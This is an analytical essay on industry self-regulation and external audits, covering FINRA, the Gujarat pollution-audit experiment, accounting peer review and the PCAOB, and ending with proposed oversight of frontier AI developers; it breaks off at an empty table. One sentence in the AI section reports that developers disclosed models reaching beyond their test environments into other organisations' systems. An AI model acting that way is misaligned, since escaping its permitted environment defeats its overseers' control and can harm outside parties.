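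American courts have also given FINRA immunity from private lawsuits for damages over its regulatory work. In *Standard Investment Chartered v. NASD* (2011), a federal appeals court extended this protection to statements the NASD had made to win its members' votes for the merger that created FINRA. Immunity lets FINRA expel a rich firm without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but it also prevents investors from recovering damages from FINRA when it overlooks a fraud. The engineering society in *Hydrolevel* had no such protection, and the lawsuit led it to publish and review its own rulings. FINRA faces no comparable pressure to reopen the cases it dropped.

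### Whom FINRA punishes

FINRA is clearly active. In 2012 it carried out more than 1,800 routine examinations of firms and 5,100 prompted by a tip or a particular concern, and it referred about 700 cases to government authorities. In 2013 it brought 1,535 disciplinary actions. Fines that year averaged about $39,000 per action, which would hurt a small broker but hardly be noticed by a large bank. FINRA can also suspend people, bar them for life and expel whole firms.

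Few of FINRA's sanctions involve investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on selling shares and must register with FINRA like other brokers. *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (Tuch, 2014) covers every disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013. In that period FINRA sanctioned 4,116 people, of whom 18 were investment bankers. Ten of the 18 had wronged their clients, and the others had wronged someone else, such as their own firm. FINRA also sanctioned 1,645 firms, seven of them for their bankers' misconduct. It sanctioned no banker for advice on a public merger or a registered share offering, which are bankers' most important deals.

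How low 18 is depends on how many investment bankers there were. FINRA had about 636,000 registered representatives at the end of 2013, and it sanctioned roughly 0.65% of that number over the period. If bankers had been sanctioned at the same rate, 18 sanctions would mean there were about 2,800 of them. There were almost certainly many more, so bankers were less likely than other brokers to be sanctioned.

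They might also have behaved better than other brokers. But Tuch used the opinions of Delaware judges, who hear many merger disputes, as an independent measure of misconduct. Some of these judges had sharply criticised particular bankers, in one case for "secretly and selfishly" manipulating the sale of a company. None of the criticised bankers had a disciplinary record with FINRA. A judge's criticism is a public and detailed lead that FINRA could have followed up with very little effort, even though it doesn't prove that a banker broke FINRA's rules.

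Tuch considers capture as an explanation but gives more weight to others. FINRA's staff lacked expertise in investment banking, and its rules for bankers were vague. It mostly waited for clients to complain and had limited power to demand documents. Investment bankers also had high status, and FINRA's stated priority was protecting investors. These factors could explain the neglect even if nobody at FINRA wanted to protect bankers. On this evidence, FINRA failed to look for misconduct, but nobody has shown that it shielded bankers deliberately. Clients are harmed either way, but the cause matters for reform because new board members would do little to fix a lack of expertise. Tuch proposes a specialised unit that looks for misconduct itself, and cheaper steps such as following up on court opinions.

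FINRA's record with ordinary financial advisers is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used records FINRA publishes to follow American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year.

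Many of these records are customer settlements, which firms sometimes pay to end a weak complaint, so 7% is not the share of advisers who broke FINRA's rules. Still, if past offenders are so much more likely to offend again, FINRA could probably have prevented a good deal of harm by barring more of them or watching them more closely. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data that made the study possible.

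However, an adviser can ask arbitrators in a forum that FINRA runs to erase a customer's complaint from these records, for example because it was false. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) examined several thousand requests and found that advisers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were more than three times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The process was therefore removing information that would have helped customers choose an adviser. FINRA tightened the process in 2023.

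### Complaints from both sides

The watchdog group POGO argues that inherent conflicts of interest undermine FINRA, and it opposed a bill that would have put investment advisers under industry-funded bodies as well. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, makes almost the opposite complaint. She argues that FINRA is no longer a self-regulator, because people from outside the industry hold most of its board seats. Its members can't control it, and the public can't either, because FINRA isn't subject to most of the checks that apply to a government agency. It sets its own budget and enforcement priorities without the SEC's input, and in 2012 it paid its chief executive about $2.25 million, while the SEC's chair earned $165,300.

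Both complaints can be partly right. A body may be free of its members' control and still neglect a powerful group of them, particularly if no outsider can make it explain why. Peirce gives good evidence of how little supervision FINRA received, but her evidence of harm is weaker, since she doesn't show that a government agency would have regulated brokers better. If the problem is that FINRA answers to nobody, her argument is also a reason not to return power to the members, because giving brokers more seats would make FINRA answer to the people it polices.

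Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. Public governors would hold 41.7% to 47.4% of the seats, not counting the chief executive's. Industry members could also form majorities on the nominations, finance and regulatory policy committees, though the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from a promise the NASD made after the Nasdaq scandal about the make-up of its board.

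FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff now decide whom to charge. The first point has some merit, because the NASD had been regulating dealers in a market it owned. But dealers also influenced enforcement by sitting on the committees that decided which cases to bring, and they would have had the same reasons to go easy on each other whoever owned Nasdaq.

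Control of the committees may matter more than the overall balance of public and industry members on the board, since a lay majority did not make the Press Complaints Commission independent. FINRA's proposal could give industry members majorities on the committees that control nominations and finance. The SEC can reject the proposal, and its decision will be a fair test of whether government oversight protects a safeguard thirty years after the scandal that led to it.

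Members are pressing for changes in enforcement as well. In July 2026 FINRA appeared open to recommendations from outside reviewers. According to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*, these could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves and easier credit for cooperating. Each of these changes may be fair, but the imbalance Stigler described is present here. Firms facing discipline have lawyers and a direct interest in how FINRA enforces its rules, while investors who might want more enforcement are scattered and mostly don't know what FINRA is considering.

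### Alpine's constitutional challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years arguing that FINRA's powers are unconstitutional. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without authorisation and charged unfair prices. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, the panel ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the misconduct. Alpine sued that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, saying the firm had violated the order more than 35,000 times and taken over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

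Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* sets out Alpine's argument as a dilemma. If FINRA is private, Congress has violated the private nondelegation doctrine by giving it too much government power with too little oversight. If FINRA is part of the government, its hearing officers hold executive power without the appointment the Constitution requires.

A federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a limited victory in November 2024. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the three judges split two to one on FINRA's wider authority but all agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion puts a broker out of business, and winning an appeal after closing may do the firm little good. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect.

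Alpine asked the U.S. Supreme Court to go further, but the Court declined in June 2025, leaving the larger constitutional questions open. The Justice Department had opposed the request, arguing that the case was a poor one for deciding the question because Alpine had already won relief on its nondelegation claim, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

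In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit. She held that the president doesn't have to appoint FINRA's officers because it is a private organisation, and that Congress may give it this role because it is subordinate to the SEC. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her as writing that the SEC keeps "plenary power" over FINRA's rules and how FINRA applies them. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she ruled Alpine would have to take its claim of a right to a jury trial directly to an appeals court. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

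Howell relied on the powers the SEC has over FINRA. In the North Carolina dental case, the Supreme Court set a stricter test, holding that a board is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actually uses its power to supervise it. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because the SEC works from a record that FINRA has compiled. Kennedy has clients to defend, but Peirce's account of how rarely the SEC looks closely supports this criticism. If a higher court considered how much supervision takes place, FINRA's position would be weaker.

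The jury claim may be the more dangerous one for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC could not use its own in-house judges to impose fines for fraud, because the accused has a right to a jury. In June 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but also raised doubts about cases decided without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In July a conservative legal group urged the appeals court in Washington to throw out penalties in a third case, arguing that no constitutional officeholder appoints FINRA's hearing officers, according to WLF's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026).

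Anyone designing a body with compulsory membership in the United States should therefore assume that a government agency must be able to overrule it and may have to approve an expulsion before it takes effect. A firm like Alpine can keep charging its customers while the agency decides, so the agency needs enough staff to act quickly. A voluntary association avoids most of these constitutional problems, but a firm it expels can stay in business.

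## Setting up an external audit that reports the truth

A government agency can overrule a self-regulatory body only in the cases it hears about. An external audit can bring cases to the agency without relying on the body's own files. But in most markets the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

### What a designer has to decide

The first decision in setting up an external audit is who selects the auditor. A firm with something to hide will look for a lenient one, and auditors who know this have a reason to become known for leniency. Instead, a regulator can choose the auditor, or the auditor can be drawn by lottery. The self-regulatory body can also choose, but if it wants to shield its members, it could pick lenient auditors for them.

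Whoever pays the auditor can also influence what gets reported. Some evidence comes from audits of whether large brands' suppliers follow a code of conduct in their factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied these audits, and a later summary (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) put the sample at nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male. The auditors weren't assigned at random, so part of the difference may come from the factories, since suppliers willing to pay for their own audits may run better factories. Still, rotating auditors and training them properly are cheap precautions.

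An honest auditor can still be wrong if the firm controls what the auditor sees. A factory that knows the date of a visit can run its filters only on that day. Responsible Care's auditors certified members' management systems, not their emissions. Auditors need the right to arrive unannounced, take their own measurements, read original records and question staff without their managers present. Firms will object that this exposes trade secrets, and sometimes they will be right. A confidentiality agreement can protect them, but whoever designs the audit should settle the wording before the first visit, because a firm could otherwise delay the audit by prolonging the negotiation.

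The report also has to reach someone who will act on it. If only the firm receives the report, it can suppress it. A self-regulatory body that is the only recipient faces the choice that Núñez and colleagues modelled, between exposing a member and keeping quiet. It is safer for the auditor to send the report to a government agency and the firm on the same day. Deciding whether to publish it is harder, because secrecy like INPO's may encourage frankness but prevents outside scrutiny. Giving the agency the full report and the public a short conclusion about each firm seems a reasonable compromise.

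Somebody must then check the auditor. The most direct way is a back-check, in which a second inspector repeats a sample of the auditor's work. The auditor must not know which part the second inspector will repeat, and the second inspector should have no prospect of working for the same firms.

Finally, the rules should set out the consequences of a bad report and of a missing one. Without consequences, the firm has no reason to fear an accurate report, but if the penalty is enormous, the firm will pay more to have the finding hidden.

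### How a firm and its auditor collude

Tirole published the standard model of this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner employs a supervisor to learn whether a worker's task was easy or hard. A worker whose task was easy wants to hide this, because the owner would then expect more for the same pay. The model carries over to a regulator, an auditor and a firm:

1. The regulator sets the auditor's pay and the firm's penalties.
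2. The auditor either finds proof of a violation or finds nothing. The auditor can hide proof but cannot invent it.
3. If there is proof, the firm can offer the auditor a secret payment to hide it.
4. The auditor hands over the proof or reports finding nothing. The regulator cannot tell whether "nothing" is true.

The firm will pay the auditor up to what exposure would cost it to suppress a damaging report. The regulator can counter this by paying the auditor at least that much for such a report. It can also soften the penalty so that the firm has less reason to bribe, but rewards cost money and softer penalties deter less. Tirole concludes that the regulator should set terms under which no bribe is worth offering, and accept that this makes supervision less useful than it would be with an incorruptible supervisor.

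Rewarding auditors for damaging reports is safe here only because they cannot invent evidence. Real auditors can record false readings, so paying them for each violation they find could encourage false accusations. Paying them for accuracy, as measured by back-checks, avoids that problem.

A firm can also pay its auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. They find that the regulator can ignore it where monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. The danger is greater where monitoring is expensive or often finds nothing, because the auditor saves the cost of the work as well as collecting the payment. A second measurement can expose this kind of deal, but searching the auditor's files for suppressed evidence can't, because the auditor never gathered any.

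#### An illustration with numbers

These figures are invented. An auditor finds a violation. Reporting it honestly would cost the auditor 40 in future fees, because the firm would hire someone else. Hiding it would cost 200 if somebody catches the lie, mostly through the loss of the auditor's licence. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, the expected cost of lying is 200 × *p*. The auditor stays honest only if this is at least 40, which means that somebody must catch at least one lie in five. (The tipping-point example earlier produced the same threshold of 0.2 because there, too, the gain from cheating was a fifth of the penalty.)

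If a regulator assigns auditors at random and the firm has no say in who comes next, an honest report no longer costs the auditor any fees. Even a small chance of getting caught is then enough to make honesty more profitable than lying. But the firm may still offer a bribe. If an honest report would cost the firm 60, it will pay up to 60 to prevent one.

| Arrangement | Auditor's gain from lying | Share of lies that somebody must catch |
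|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses the auditor | 40 | 20% |
| Firm chooses the auditor and pays a bribe of 60 | 100 | 50% |
| Random assignment | 0 | Anything above zero |
| Random assignment and a bribe of 60 | 60 | 30% |

Random assignment probably helps more than the table suggests, because it keeps a firm from choosing an auditor who is known to take bribes. To bribe an assigned auditor, the firm has to risk making the offer to someone honest.

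These percentages are shares of lies caught, and reaching them may require back-checking a larger share of audits. If a back-check exposes only half of the lies it covers, catching 20% of lies requires back-checking 40% of audits.

The penalty also has to grow with the auditor's business. If an auditor keeps 400 in fees by lying for ten clients, and back-checks have a 20% chance of catching each lie, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one. A fixed penalty of 200 costs the auditor only about 179 on average, so lying is still profitable. Losing a licence works better than a fixed fine because the auditor loses the fees from all ten clients.

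### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has had compulsory pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court introduced them because government inspections were failing. Each plant with a high potential to pollute hired and paid a certified auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the court barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

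Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the samples. The regulator only skimmed the reports, and the industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

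Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. About nine in ten made textiles. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

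1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and typically about ten days later. These colleges audited a different class of plant, so they were not competing for the same clients.
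4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

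#### What the auditors reported

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 56% in back-checks. This 29-percentage-point gap measures how often auditors falsely reported a reading as legal. Under the new rules, the gap fell to about 5 points.

Many of the false readings were only just legal, probably because a reading far below the limit might have attracted attention. The pattern was clearest for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke:

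| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Even under the new rules, auditors reported far more of these readings than the back-checkers found, so the reform did not end false reporting.

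Auditors who knew how to measure pollution reported different results depending on the terms of the job. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old. The difference therefore wasn't just due to honest auditors volunteering for the new system and leaving the dishonest ones in the old.

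#### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how much readings usually vary. This comparison leaves out plants that were getting extra government inspections in a parallel experiment. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change.

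The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose because the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. Plants mostly cut pollution only where an honest report would have led to a penalty, so audits can deter firms only if someone is prepared to punish the violations they report.

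The size of the cut is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including the same plants' past violations.

#### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, pooled fees, back-checks and pay for accuracy each contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

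The timing gives some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy works. Under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, as one would expect if plants were cleaning up. It then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began. This suggests that auditors had still been underreporting pollution and stopped when it cost them money. Back-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. When the colleges began checking plants still under the old rules, auditors who had recently been checked reported more accurately at those plants.

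The parts of the package probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and do no more work. If firms still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even with back-checks. And even an auditor whom the regulator assigns at random can't take samples if the fee doesn't cover them. Adopting only part of the package therefore may not bring a proportional share of the benefit.

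The experiment also did not test whether an industry would pay into a central fund, because the researchers raised the money for it. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new rules did not change that share. These may have included the dirtiest plants. The trial lasted two years, and over a longer period back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors too. The researchers estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

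Pollution is also easy to measure. An auditor can sample waste water in a day without knowing the company, but an accountant may need months to understand a client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. The auditor then has time to learn, but may also become friendly with the firm.

### When accountants reviewed each other

American accounting firms that audited public companies also needed someone to check their work. From 1977 the profession did this itself. About 1,200 firms belonged to a section of their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and each had another accounting firm review its work every three years. A separate Public Oversight Board, funded by members' dues, oversaw the reviews.

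In a review of this kind, the reviewer is also a competitor and may soon be under review, so a firm that is harsh on others could expect the same in return. By 2001 five firms dominated the profession. PricewaterhouseCoopers had reviewed KPMG, KPMG had reviewed Ernst & Young, and Deloitte had reviewed Arthur Andersen. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story about a draft SEC report on the system. According to that story, the large firms often found major flaws in each other's audits but gave each other high marks in public. In the 1999 review of KPMG, for example, PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards.

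The SEC never finished the report. CNN (2002) quoted an agency spokeswoman as saying it "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became chairman. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and their association, though CNN found no specific information that he had cancelled it.

Peer review did sometimes lead to criticism or punishment. Ernst & Young gave a critical opinion of McGladrey & Pullen, a firm outside the big five, and the section expelled one firm, named after a single accountant, that had failed its review and not carried out the remedies it agreed to. As with the bodies in Núñez's model, a record of punishing small members is weak evidence of how the reviewers would treat a large one.

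#### Andersen's clean review

Andersen audited Enron, a large energy company in Houston. In November 2001 Enron announced that it would correct several years of its accounts, and in December it went bankrupt. Deloitte had almost finished reviewing Andersen when Enron made the announcement. The two firms were due to hold their closing meeting less than a week later, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

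Deloitte then also examined other audits by Andersen's Houston office and reviewed Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transaction that had gone wrong at Enron. But it did not look at the Enron audits, because the profession's rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean opinion overall, and the Board's staff, who had spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, agreed. Andersen's previous review, in 1998, had reported no problems either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

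Deloitte did criticize poor documentation on some jobs and weak communication with clients' audit committees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). The clean opinion may still have been accurate. It meant that Andersen had a reasonable system for controlling quality, and under the profession's rules it gave no assurance about any single audit. No evidence here shows that Deloitte meant to protect Andersen. The rules alone were enough to keep the reviewers away from the audits most likely to be bad, because those are the ones people sue over.

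A different committee was supposed to handle audits in litigation. It did not meet the accountants who had done the work, and it only occasionally read their working papers. When it referred someone for an ethics investigation, the investigators waited for the lawsuit to end, which often took several years.

#### How the profession starved its overseer

On paper, the Public Oversight Board was independent because it set its own budget and appointed its own members. In January 2000 the SEC revealed that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of the rules that keep auditors financially independent of their clients. At the SEC's request, the Board had begun checking other firms for the same problem. In May the accountants' section told the Board it would not pay for the work, and the Board had to stop. Its longest-serving member called this "the worst incident in my 17 years".

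The five big firms agreed to a narrower review the next month. In January 2002 the Board was still waiting for documents it had requested the previous July, and the firms had not signed a confidentiality agreement. The rights to set a budget and conduct reviews were of little use while the members controlled the money and the files.

In 2000 an expert panel recommended that reviewers treat the Board, which represented the public, as their main client. The profession's peer review committee refused and had reports addressed to itself and the reviewed firm instead.

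On 17 January 2002 Pitt proposed a new regulator for the profession, after leaving the Board out of his talks with the accountants. Three days later the Board voted to close. It then told Congress that a successor would need, among other things, compulsory fees from public companies, its own staff to inspect the largest firms every year, and the power to demand documents and testimony.

### The PCAOB and the limits of inspection

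Congress adopted much of this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation whose members the SEC appoints. Public companies and brokers must pay its fees, so accounting firms can't cut off its money. The board licenses firms that audit public companies, can fine them, and inspects the largest every year.

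The Act changed who checks the auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own. Three former SEC chairmen had testified for making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere, including this one, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The PCAOB therefore has to catch enough bad audits to outweigh the fees an auditor would lose by upsetting a client.

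There is some evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These are indirect measures of a good audit, and countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways. But clients dislike such warnings and reports of weaknesses, so the result fits the idea that inspection makes auditors more willing to upset the clients who pay them.

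#### The KPMG leak

A back-check loses most of its effect if the auditor knows in advance which work will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired supplied the lists, with help from people still at the PCAOB. KPMG personnel then reviewed and improved the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived.

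In the invented example above, an auditor who knew which 20% of reports the back-checkers would visit could safely lie in the other 80%. The leak would likewise have improved KPMG's inspection results without improving the audits that nobody was going to inspect. KPMG learned of the leak from an internal source in 2017 and told the regulators. In 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered staff cheating on training exams.

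The leak happened even though the PCAOB had its own funding and its own inspectors. They had skills that the firms wanted, and a firm can offer an inspector a job later. The people designing an audit can reduce this risk by choosing the sample late, telling few people what is in it, and making inspectors wait before they join a firm they have inspected.

#### Where the PCAOB stands in 2026

The six largest audit firms did better in the PCAOB's latest inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Better audits could explain this, but so could more lenient inspectors or firms that had learned what inspectors look for. An outside measure, such as how many companies later have to correct their accounts, would help distinguish between these explanations.

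In June, the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans for revamped inspections and a new standard for firms' quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The next month, the PCAOB named a 12-member council to advise on the inspection changes (Bramwell, 2026, *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*). It has also begun asking the public to comment on its agendas for new standards and rules, and it revised them after the first round of comments (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

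Anyone can comment, but accounting firms have far more reason to do so than a person with a pension. This makes it more worrying that in August the PCAOB was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The SEC still appoints the board and the firms still can't withhold its funds, so this is far from the situation in 2000. But the closure would leave investors with one fewer advocate inside the PCAOB while it rewrites its inspections.

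Enforcement may be moving in the other direction. In November the PCAOB set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, as Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Tuch blamed a lack of expertise for much of FINRA's neglect of investment bankers. Specialist units could prevent the same failure at the PCAOB if they bring cases against the largest firms.

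## The oversight bodies proposed for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have no equivalent of FINRA or the PCAOB. No American law requires them to join an industry body that can inspect or fine them. During 2026, company executives, policy writers and the White House proposed several ways to fill this gap. They disagreed most about whether anyone in government should be able to overrule the companies.

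### From a research forum to a FINRA for AI

AI developers have had a trade body since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund and direct the Forum. It supports safety research, publishes shared practices for testing models and gives members a way to warn each other about threats. It does not license models or rule on complaints. A company that left would lose some information and perhaps some standing with officials, but it could still sell its models.

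In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Inflection. The companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts", and some of the commitments called for outside oversight. But Fortune (2023) noted that the companies did not say who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

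In April 2026 *Lawfare*, a website about law and national security, published a plan for an industry organisation to regulate AI developers under government supervision. Google published its own framework in June. In July Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a US-led standards body similar to FINRA. He wrote that testing frontier models required a "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" approach (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

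A draft executive order on overseeing AI developers stalled in August. In September, CNN reported that leaders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before their release. According to Rubio-Licht, Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which began before that month's public alarm about AI safety. The companies reportedly planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to run it without government oversight.

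That last detail makes the comparison with FINRA misleading. A body without compulsory membership or a supervisor like the SEC would have more in common with the Frontier Model Forum than with FINRA, although unlike the Forum it would test models. Its founders would also have to decide what happens when a model fails. If the developer could release it anyway, the body's role would be advisory. If not, three companies would be deciding when their rivals could sell a product, and a rival whose model failed would have good reason to sue, as Hydrolevel did.

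### What the White House accord contains

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a two-page document with one page of signatures. The administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

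The companies were under pressure to sign a safety agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

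Under the accord, whose text webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, each company commits to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also has to keep its models from hacking into systems.
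2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A committee of independent directors.** It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

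Large banks organise their risk management in much the same way, and the design is reasonable, but government examiners also inspect banks. The accord has no equivalent layer. The auditor reports to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers provides for sharing the findings with a government agency or another developer.

If each company decides what its controls are for, an auditor can truthfully report that a weak control is working "as intended." Responsible Care's certification had the same weakness.

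Directors will be more independent at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its board. A committee there could not easily stop a release he wanted, but it could still ask hard questions and record the answers in writing, which could help a court or legislature that later wants to find out what the company knew.

The accord also creates no self-regulatory body. It consists of six parallel promises, and no organisation could investigate or expel a signatory. The closest it comes to a common institution is an agreement to meet regularly and update safety standards as models improve. These meetings could grow into a standards body, but for now they resemble what the Frontier Model Forum already does.

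Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord created no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which makes it awkward for them to oppose the same measures in a bill. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States is keeping to self-regulation for now. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,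 was more critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though both had made the 2023 commitments and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia signed, although it earns most of its money by selling chips to the other developers. The accord therefore leaves out part of the American industry, and its signatories differ from those of every earlier scheme.

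### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. In October the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening. The first two columns below show the commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), and the third shows what a company could still decide for itself.

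| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
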